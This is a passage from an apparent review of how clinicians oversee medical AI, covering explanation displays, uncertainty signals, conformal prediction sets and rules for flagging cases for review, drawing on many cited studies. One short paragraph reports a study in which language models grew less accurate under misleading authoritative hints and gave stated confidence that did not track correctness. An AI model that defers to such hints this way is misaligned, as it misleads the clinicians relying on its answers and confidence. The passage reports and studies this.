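SHAP values also don't show what causes an outcome, and *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) warns against reading them as causal effects. The paper discusses a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, for which SHAP ranked sedative use among the leading inputs. Sedated patients may be sicker and have more tubes and catheters, so the weight gives a doctor no reason to think that stopping the sedative would prevent an infection.

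Feature weights can also mislead when inputs are missing. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. For heart rate, 91% of the patients had a zero. The model treated a zero for blood urea nitrogen as a sign of lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look well. A display could therefore list "blood urea" as a reassuring factor when nobody had done the test. Feature weights also leave out anything the model never received, such as the patient having turned grey that morning.

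SHAP values also don't show whether the input data were correct. If a clerk types a lactate of 6.0 instead of 0.6, lactate gets a large positive weight, correctly calculated from the wrong value. A list of weights could still help the reviewer notice the error if it shows each value next to its weight. Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) propose a similar use in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*. Their model predicts which patients at a hospital in Southampton will need care after they leave, and they see SHAP partly as a way to point staff to the data they should review before deciding.

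For images, the equivalent of a list of weights is a heat map. Some methods cover up one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. Grad-CAM, the most common method, instead uses the network's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network. It colors the regions that counted most toward a diagnosis. Both kinds of map show which regions mattered, but not what the network detected there. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the lower left lung can't tell from the map whether the network responded to fluid, an old scar or the edge of a pacemaker.

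Feature weights are estimates, so developers should at least check that they are stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and failing the model if its leading inputs keep changing rank or direction. This tests whether an explanation is repeatable but doesn't show that a clinician will use it well.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

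Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies that asked people, mostly clinicians, to evaluate explanations of image-reading AI. Of these studies, 37 included heat maps or other attribution methods. Participants generally liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, and results for understanding were similar.

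More trust helps only if the AI is right. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 at low risk of bias.

One of those eight, by Jin and colleagues, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from looking at the scan again, since the heat map always came last. Of the changes the neurosurgeons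 made to their decisions because of the heat map, 31% were for the worse. If the rest were improvements, the heat maps must have changed few decisions, because accuracy rose by less than a point.

Adding detail to an explanation can make it less useful. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses: first a confidence score, then a map of the tumor, then a more elaborate map that also showed confidence. The clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with the fuller explanations than with the AI's answer alone, and they found the fuller explanations harder to understand.

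Results from real clinics are scarce and mixed. Carlile and colleagues introduced an AI with heat maps in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues reported that explainable AI helped clinicians in three centers grade narrowed neck arteries more accurately, but the improvement may have come more from the AI than from its explanations.

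The most relevant studies for a reviewer are those in which the AI was sometimes wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 mammogram decisions from 92 radiologists and found that heat maps, with or without numbers attached, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The explanations were handmade, which if anything should have made them clearer than the output of a real attribution method. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

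An explanation can make a reviewer more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier study in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than radiologists without them but overruled wrong outputs less often. The gain must have come from cases in which the AI was right, so both the wrong-overturn rate and the catch rate in the earlier formula fell. That may be a good trade if the AI is accurate, but it is a bad one if the hospital relies on the reviewer to notice when the AI fails.

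Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Their randomized trial in *JAMA* gave hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases involving pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to MDedge, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanatory heat maps highlighted irrelevant features,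 such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have used this to recognize that the model was faulty, but they mostly failed to do so.

### Trials of SHAP lists and written explanations

Most of this evidence is about heat maps. A list of named inputs might work better, because "lactate" means more to a clinician than a red patch. There is less evidence on lists, and much of it measures the wrong thing.

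*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested how 63 surgeons and physicians responded to advice about ordering blood before surgery. They made each decision before and after seeing the advice, which came alone, with a SHAP display, or with SHAP and an explanation in clinical language. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily with the clinical explanation. Senior doctors moved an average of 34% of the way toward the advice when it came alone, 57% with SHAP, and 73% with SHAP and the clinical explanation. These figures measure persuasion, so a display that moved doctors just as far toward bad advice would score equally well.

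*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar limitation. Explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice they saw was correct, so anything that led them to follow it more often would also have made them more accurate.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer* compared SHAP with two other explanation formats. Ten experienced clinicians judged whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, and some of the model's predictions were deliberately wrong. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians still went along with the model 86% of the time, whichever format they saw. Ten people are too few to settle much, but the result doesn't support the idea that a list of reasons makes clinicians skeptical.

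Feature weights don't always make reviewers more willing to trust or use a model's estimate, either, even when the weights are exact and not SHAP approximations. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes two studies of British general practitioners who used a cancer risk model. In the first, by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the doctors' inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time after they saw the model's estimate, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changes brought them closer to clinical guidelines. In the follow-up, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of the model's own regression weights, but it made the doctors no more willing to trust or use the estimate.

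Language models can now write the explanation in fluent prose. In a study published in 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested such explanations with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from images, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that an explanation that helps an expert can mislead a beginner. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making* (2026) gives the results. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw an explanation. The physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the answer alone and by 17.7% with the explanation, a difference that was not statistically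 significant. The explanations also made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a reviewer decide when to ask for a second opinion.

Some other formats look more promising. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues include, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Both formats make the clinician compare alternatives, which may be why they helped. But the samples were tiny, and the largest study in the review to favor example-based explanations tested 118 people who were not medical experts. A hospital could reasonably try these formats but shouldn't rely on them yet.

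### What clinicians ask for

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same patient's risk, based on seven clinical measurements, with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an anchor. A counterfactual gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different prediction. An anchor is an if-then rule that fixes the prediction whatever the other values are.

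Most of the interviewees preferred the SHAP chart because they could take it in at a glance. They found the anchor too superficial. They liked the counterfactual because it suggested something to do. But a statement like "The risk would be low if potassium were 4.2" describes the model, and a hurried doctor could read it as a treatment plan. The interviewees also wanted normal ranges and trends, which a plain SHAP chart doesn't show. Haas and colleagues conclude that no single method was enough and recommend a quick overview with further detail for those who want it.

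Intensive care clinicians also wanted to see trends. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* compared three ways to explain a prediction that a patient will need a breathing tube, and clinicians found a SHAP chart that showed changes over time the most useful. A heart rate of 110 means something different in a patient who was at 140 an hour ago than in one who was at 80.

Clinicians also want to know what to do next. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in dementia care, asks whether a 70% likelihood means the doctor should start treatment or order another scan. A list of weights doesn't answer that question. The review points to PEIRS, an older system in which pathologists maintained about 950 rules that added comments to laboratory results and suggested next steps.

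These requests deserve attention, but clinicians are not always good judges of what helps them. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's explanations. The usual way to choose a display is to ask clinicians which one they like, which favors displays that make them feel informed. Testing their understanding directly is better, although clinicians who understand a weight may still miss a wrong prediction. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) tested understanding by giving 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians eight assessments each.

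### Readable models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes medical decisions should use models that people can read directly rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* endorses her view and adds that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. A readable model's weights are the actual calculation, so they can't misdescribe it. The pneumonia model also supports her view on accuracy, as does a second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted hospital readmission from almost 4,000 inputs with an AUC of 0.783, practically the same as the best unreadable method they tried.

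The opposing view is that hospitals should require proof that a system works instead of explanations of its output. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Kang and colleagues summarize a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that explanations added after the fact are often superficial, don't guarantee performance, and reinforce people's tendency to see what they already believe. The bedside trials have mostly supported their argument.

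The asthma case is the obvious reply, since the faulty model would have passed a test on past records. A trial on new patients might have caught the fault, but only after some people with asthma had gone home untreated. But inspection has limits too. Doctors noticed the asthma term because they know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, and they would have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations. The readmission model also had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully.

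The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different tasks. Before launch, a hospital should prefer a model that experts can read if it performs about as well as the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view, accepting explanations added afterwards if developers test them rigorously but keeping readable models as a benchmark. For mammograms and other images, there is often no readable model of similar accuracy, so hospitals have to rely mostly on testing. At the bedside, the case for validation is stronger whatever the type of model. A hospital shouldn't count a list of weights as a safeguard unless it can show that its nurses catch more errors with the list than without it.

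### What a useful display contains

A hospital may still want to show weights, because clinicians ask for them and they can expose a bad input. The display should then help with things that a reviewer can actually check. For the 80-year-old with pneumonia, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in plain terms | 17% risk of death | Whether the patient looks much sicker or better than that |
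| Main inputs that raised the score, with value, time and normal range | Lactate 4.1, taken at 02:10, normal below 2 | Whether the value is right and still current |
| Main inputs that lowered it | Asthma | Whether the reassurance makes medical sense |
| Missing or old inputs | Blood urea not measured | Whether to order the test before relying on the score |
| What the model never receives | Appearance, chest pain today, treatment since admission | Whether something outside the record changes the picture |
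| Next step | Senior review within the hour | Whether the step suits this patient |

The rows on inputs that lowered the score and inputs that were missing matter most, because many displays omit them and they are relevant to patients the model wrongly clears. The FDA also asks in its guidance for missing values to be shown. But this information is useful only if it appears in the chart of every patient with a score, not just in alerts.

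The list should be short and group inputs that measure the same thing. For one patient in the readmission study, the four largest terms were all counts of hospital stays, in total and over the past 12, six and three months. A reviewer could easily mistake these for four separate reasons. Replacing them with "Frequent recent admissions" would take one line and leave room for other factors. Trends and the full list of weights can go on a second screen.

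The wording also needs care. "Asthma lowered the score" is accurate, but with "Asthma lowers this patient's risk" the hospital would be stating the model's mistake as fact.

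## Giving the reviewer an uncertainty signal

A reviewer with many cases and little time most needs to know how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Feature weights don't show this, and many systems don't indicate it at all. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

Developers can add an uncertainty signal in several ways, each of which detects some kinds of doubtful prediction and misses others. A hospital should find out which kinds a signal detects before showing it to anyone.

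### Three reasons for doubt

Some patients would be ambiguous even to an excellent doctor with the same information as the model. An elderly man with breathlessness, a mild fever and shadows on both lungs, for example, could have pneumonia, heart failure or both. Other patients resemble few people in the model's training data. A sepsis model trained on general wards may have little relevant data for scoring a woman who gave birth an hour ago. The input can also be faulty. Kang and colleagues point out that clinical data are often missing, outdated or recorded in free-text notes that a model can't read, and that even a small change of format can cause errors.

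The right response to high uncertainty depends on its cause. If the case is ambiguous, the patient may need another test or a second opinion. If the patient is unlike those in the model's training data, the reviewer should give the output little weight and assess the patient as usual. If the input is faulty, someone should correct it and run the model again. A reviewer who sees only "uncertainty 0.9" can't tell which of these to do.

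*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates missing data from medical ambiguity. It has 750 questions about real hospital records, and an AI system must answer each with yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If staff didn't measure creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in that time, the right answer is "lack of data". If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the results may exist but the usual thresholds don't apply, so the right answer is "medically ambiguous". All 16 systems tested erred more often by giving a firm yes or no on indeterminate cases than by withholding an answer on clear ones.

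### What the common signals detect

The simplest signal is the model's own probability. If it is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients given a risk of 70% have the disease. A probability near 50%, or one spread over several diagnoses, reasonably suggests that the case is ambiguous. But calibration only describes patients as a group. In a hospital where 8% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gave every patient a risk of 8% would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer could not use it to pick out doubtful cases.

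Language models can also state their confidence, but it may not be calibrated. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, misleading hints made the models less accurate. When the hints seemed to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Another signal is disagreement among models. Developers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The copies mostly agree where training data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, the predictions are less constrained and vary more, so disagreement can indicate that a patient is unlike those in the training data. Dropout, a method that takes less computing, compares repeated runs of a single network with different random parts switched off each time. But copies trained on the same records can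 make the same mistake. Ten copies of the pneumonia model, for example, would probably all have learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Tests for unfamiliar inputs measure how closely a patient's data resemble the training data, regardless of the diagnosis. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label comes from such a test. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a different one, in which part of a network compresses the patient's data into a few numbers and another part tries to rebuild the original data from them. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar patient. The method gives more weight to the inputs that mattered most to the prediction, so it can also list which inputs caused the doubt, and a reviewer can then check them. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and about half of its uncertainty came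 from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this replied that a yes or no was not enough and that the doctor must know how much the man smoked.

### A conformal example

In conformal prediction, the signal is the size of the set of possible diagnoses. In the most common version, developers set aside some patients with known diagnoses and do not train the model on them. Suppose they have 99 of these calibration patients and will accept a 10% chance that the set leaves out the true diagnosis.

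1. For each calibration patient, they subtract from one the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the true diagnosis got 0.90, the score is 0.10. If it got only 0.20, the score is 0.80, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.72.
3. For each new patient, the set includes every diagnosis that would score 0.72 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.28.

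| Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Pneumonia |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | All three |

Choosing the 90th score gives the set a 90% chance of including the true diagnosis, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. If it falls in the first 90, it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the set includes the diagnosis. This holds however good the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets.

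The method can produce an empty set, and a display must allow for this. If the model chose among four diagnoses and gave each 0.25, none would reach the 0.28 threshold. A hurried nurse could take a blank space as reassurance when it should mean that no diagnosis fits well.

A set can be more useful than a score alone because it names the alternatives. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer models, the set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the set included "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in their level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. That would give a doctor a reason to order more HER2 testing before treatment.

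These figures need careful interpretation, because a set that listed every diagnosis would always contain the right one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods in retinal screening, shows how little we can learn about a model from its coverage (the share of patients whose set contains the right diagnosis). One model had extremely low coverage before the conformal step, which brought it close to the target without correcting the model's probabilities.

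### What the 90% leaves out

The guarantee is an average over patients like those in the calibration group. Suppose that coverage is 92% for 900 patients under 80 and 72% for 100 older patients. The sets then contain the true diagnosis for 828 younger patients and 72 older ones, or 900 of the 1,000. This meets a 90% guarantee, but the sets miss the true diagnosis for 28% of the older patients. Developers can calibrate separately for older patients if they have enough of them, and they should at least report coverage by group. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports coverage by group for language models, where conformal sets can be built from a model's answers to the same question asked many times. On questions about diagnostic tests, coverage ranged from 87% to 94% across three models.

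A single diagnosis doesn't have a 90% chance of being right, either. If 700 of the 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and all 100 misses are among them, one in seven of those diagnoses is wrong, and the reviewer would probably have treated all 700 as safe.

The argument about ranks doesn't hold at a new hospital if its patients are sicker or its scanner is different, because their scores then don't come from the same population as the calibration scores. More than 10% of the new scores could be above 0.72, and the sets would then miss the true diagnosis more often than promised. The hospital would need to recalibrate on its own patients.

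A hospital would also need enough patients to calibrate on. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a model that classifies images of colon tissue, aiming for 90% coverage. When they used only 10 images, 19% of the calibrations produced coverage below 85%. About 20% would be expected, because the cutoff is the highest of the 10 scores, and the chance that all 10 fall within the lowest 85% of scores is 0.85¹⁰. With 200 images, shortfalls of this size disappeared. The usual guarantee is for average coverage over many calibrations, but a hospital is likely to calibrate once and use the result for months. With 99 patients, as in the example, actual coverage would usually lie between about 83% and 95%.

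### Wrong without a warning

A model can be badly wrong without giving any signal of uncertainty. Suppose a model sorts retinal scans into healthy eyes and three diseases. It has to divide all of the probability among those four answers, whatever scan it receives. A scan of some other disease may look enough like one of the three that the model gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.97. The conformal set then contains only that diagnosis, and an ensemble of similar models may well agree on it.

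Wang and colleagues measured how often a scan of a disease the model had never learned got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar scan, where 50% is chance. A score based on how widely the model spread its probabilities reached only 39%, so the model tended to be more confident about the unknown diseases. Disagreement among models reached 50%. The reconstruction method that Wang and colleagues developed reached 98%, although independent researchers should confirm that before a hospital relies on it. The standard signals did much better on microscope images of unfamiliar bone marrow cells, at 88% and 94%, so a good result on one kind of image is weak evidence about another.

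Language models have the same problem. Maximin Lange, who tests them on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a recommendation for an unfamiliar kind of patient would carry the same confidence score as one for a textbook case.

Faulty inputs can be even harder to detect. The mistyped lactate of 6.0 described earlier makes the record look like that of a typical very sick patient. The model's prediction has high confidence, its copies produce similar predictions, and a test for unfamiliar inputs does not flag the record. A person can catch the error only by comparing the value with earlier results or looking at the patient.

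| Signal | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar patient | Faulty input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | Usually detects it | Unreliable | Detects it only if the fault makes the case look borderline |
| Disagreement among models | Sometimes detects it | Often detects it, but can fail completely | Unreliable |
| Conformal set | Usually grows larger | Unreliable without an added test, such as COMPOSER's | Unreliable |
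| Test for unfamiliar inputs | Not designed for this | Designed for this | Detects implausible values, but not plausible wrong ones |

### How clinicians respond

Even a good uncertainty signal helps only if clinicians use it well, and few studies have tested whether they do. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only two tested showing clinicians the AI's certainty. In one, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI indicated high certainty, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, explanations helped experts with low-certainty advice but did not help nonexperts.

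In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescription bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. For half the pharmacists, the AI showed only whether the pill's color, shape and other features matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities from 50 dropout runs. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. In each set of 100, the AI wrongly recommended accepting two misfilled bottles and rejecting 16 correct ones.

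Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept a misfilled bottle. They resisted that advice 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% without it. But each group of 15 pharmacists saw only two such bottles per person, so the difference is 25 out of 30 against 23 out of 30. The published percentages and bottle counts give a fuller picture:

| | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
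|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 81% | 86% |
| Wrong-overturn rate | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Misfilled bottles accepted | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Correct bottles rejected | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| All decisions correct | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The histogram seems to have made pharmacists more likely to reject bottles in general, including correct ones that the AI had recommended accepting. In a pharmacy this may be a good trade-off, because a needless rejection leads to a second check, while the wrong drug can seriously harm someone. In breast screening, a similar shift would send more healthy women for further tests. The trade-off would also be worse at the AI's real accuracy, which was 98.5% before Lester and colleagues added errors for the experiment.

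A companion study, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, found that the uncertainty display increased the pharmacists' trust in the AI, yet those who saw it overruled more of the AI's correct advice.

### The traffic-light trial

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a simpler display in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), which followed their earlier work on how wrong AI advice affects physicians. Seventy-two physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 whenever they wished. The advice contained a deliberate, clinically significant error in three of the six cases.

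According to the registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the physicians held medical registration in Pakistan and had at least 10 hours of training in using language models. They worked through the cases in random order in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. The researchers generated the advice beforehand, so everyone who opened it for a given case read the same text.

The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw two cues. At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that was a confidence rating for the particular case, with a traffic-light color. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average set the color:

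- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%.

Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers. According to Syfrah (2026), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, giving findings for and against each one, and proposing sensible next steps. The final diagnosis counted most, with 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable one. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016).

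This is encouraging, but the reason for the improvement is unclear. The physicians saw both cues together, so the general reminder about accuracy may explain most of the gain. The main score also combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so a higher average could mean that physicians caught more errors, made better use of good advice, or both.

Much also depends on how closely the colors matched the errors. If all three flawed recommendations were red and none of the sound ones was, the trial tested a nearly perfect alarm, which no hospital is likely to have. The trial's abstract doesn't report the colors, and the registered rules don't determine them. Those rules required complete confidence from all three models for green, so some of the sound recommendations may well have been orange.

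Another limitation is that the researchers planted the errors. A second model may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models with similar training can make the same natural errors. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, so it might be less likely to catch its own mistakes. A convincing follow-up would use errors the AI made by itself and report results separately for each color.

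### Other displays

In a small study by Wang and colleagues, five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the scores gave the experts no reason to doubt them. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the experts would have done worse without the scores. When they then saw which parts of the image caused the uncertainty, they tended to become less confident in the wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but the effect on those with low scores was mixed.

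Much of the other evidence concerns whether clinicians like the display. Nurses in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) found conformal intervals clearer and more trustworthy than simpler ones. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Saving time on correct outlines is useful, but the display did harm if the physicians also hurried through incorrect ones.

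Physicians are not especially good at judging for themselves when to trust the AI. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians made this judgment for each case and were right 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not make this judgment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

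### When the clinicians are unsure too

Chatrath and colleagues' benchmark gives some reason to doubt that people can settle the uncertain cases sent to them. To produce reference answers for their 750 questions, they had three models from different companies investigate each case. The models agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183 and gave three different answers on 11. Clinicians then gave their own verdicts on a sample of 75 cases, of which 70 had a majority answer. They agreed with the models in all 46 unanimous cases, but with the majority in only 18 of the 24 split ones.

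Disagreement among the models was therefore a good guide to where the errors were. All six answers that the clinician disputed came from the roughly one-third of cases where the models disagreed, and each time the clinician sided with the outvoted model. The clinician disputed none of the answers in the 46 unanimous cases, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 6%.

Two clinicians independently reviewed each of 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them, but they agreed least on the cases where the models had disagreed. A hospital that sent only those cases to a reviewer would be asking for human judgment where the answer depends most on which clinician gives it. Clinicians may be even less consistent than this suggests, because these clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the patient's record themselves. Reading the same reports probably brought their answers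 closer together.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus, examiners were less confident when wrong AI guidance led them to change their decision for the worse. The AI's assessment was also often unstable in those cases.

An uncertainty signal can also miss ambiguous cases. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians rated each case by how urgently the person needed care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.04 in 217 cases that divided them and 0.86 in the cases that the researchers classed as having a consensus. The 12 language models in the study generally gave less varied answers than the physicians. A model might therefore repeat one answer five times in a case that divides five doctors,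 and a hospital that used the model's consistency to decide which cases to review would miss that case.

The difficulty is worst for ambiguous patients. If competent doctors disagree about a case, another doctor's opinion does little to settle it, and the hospital may do better to order another test, ask two people to read the case separately, or record that no firm answer exists. Reviewers can help more when the input is faulty or when the training data lacked a kind of patient they know. A nurse can question a recorded lactate of 6.0 if the patient is sitting up and eating lunch, and an eye specialist may immediately recognize a disease that was missing from the training data. Before a hospital turns an uncertainty signal into a flag, it should check whether the signal picks out cases like these or mainly the ones that doctors disagree about.

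## Choosing which cases to flag

Few hospitals can have a clinician check every output of a busy AI system, so most need a rule for choosing which cases to review. The rule can select cases by the patient's risk, the model's uncertainty or disagreement between the clinician and the AI, or it can select them at random. The rule matters as much as the reviewer's skill, because reviewers can't correct errors in cases they don't see.

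### Four rules

A high-risk rule flags the patients with the highest scores, as sepsis alerts do. If people review only the flagged cases, they won't see the patients the AI wrongly scored as low risk. But the rule can help catch people's own misses when they have already read every case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this use on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and any that got the software's top risk score also went to a consensus conference. This raised the conference's caseload from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, and led to the detection of 10 more cancers.

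A high-uncertainty rule flags the cases in which the model is least sure. In a study of old mammograms by Verboom and colleagues, an AI chose "normal" or "recall" on its own when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. Radiology Business reports that this cut the radiologists' workload by about 38%. According to Healthcare in Europe, 6.6 cancers were detected and 23.7 women recalled per 1,000 screened, both similar to ordinary double reading. Under this rule, reviewers can see both misses and false alarms, but not the cases in which the model is confidently wrong.

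A disagreement rule needs a clinician's own judgment on each case before the AI's answer appears, so it saves less work, but it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty estimates. In the Aberdeen service, the software sent back mammograms that two people had cleared. The German alert works the same way, appearing after a clinician has read a scan as normal. The rule misses errors that the clinician and the AI both make.

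Random selection is a poor way to correct errors, since a random 5% of cases contains only about 5% of the errors. But it is the only one of these rules that gives a fair estimate of how many errors the others miss. If a hospital checks 300 random unflagged cases and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged cases is below 1%.

### A threshold on uncertainty

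The simplest uncertainty rule has one line:

flag the case if U > t

Here U is the uncertainty score and t is the threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OA-MAP*, describe a research system that uses this rule with t = 0.5. It predicts whether a patient's knee osteoarthritis will get worse. Separate models use the MRI scan, X-ray measurements and clinical data such as age and pain, and a combined model makes the final prediction. U is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

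| Component | What raises it | Value for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The separate models' scores lie close to their cutoffs | 0.78 |
| Conflict | The separate models give opposite answers | 0.10 |
| Literature | Few published studies support the inputs that mattered most, or studies contradict them | 0.86 |

The average for this patient was 0.58, so the system flagged the case for review. The clinician can then look at the MRI regions that the software marked as abnormal and correct any mistakes. The system then recalculates its prediction.

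Correcting an input is a clearer task than judging whether a risk score looks right, but it's unclear how well the flag finds errors. The literature component triggered the flag in this case, because a value of 0.62 or lower would have kept the average below the threshold. Thin research on an input affects every patient for whom that input matters, so it is weak evidence that this patient's prediction is wrong. The combined model's own score was 0.81, well above its cutoff of 0.45, but that margin isn't used to calculate U. Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 people, but they didn't test whether flagged predictions were wrong more often or whether clinicians' corrections improved them, so the 0.5 threshold remains unvalidated.

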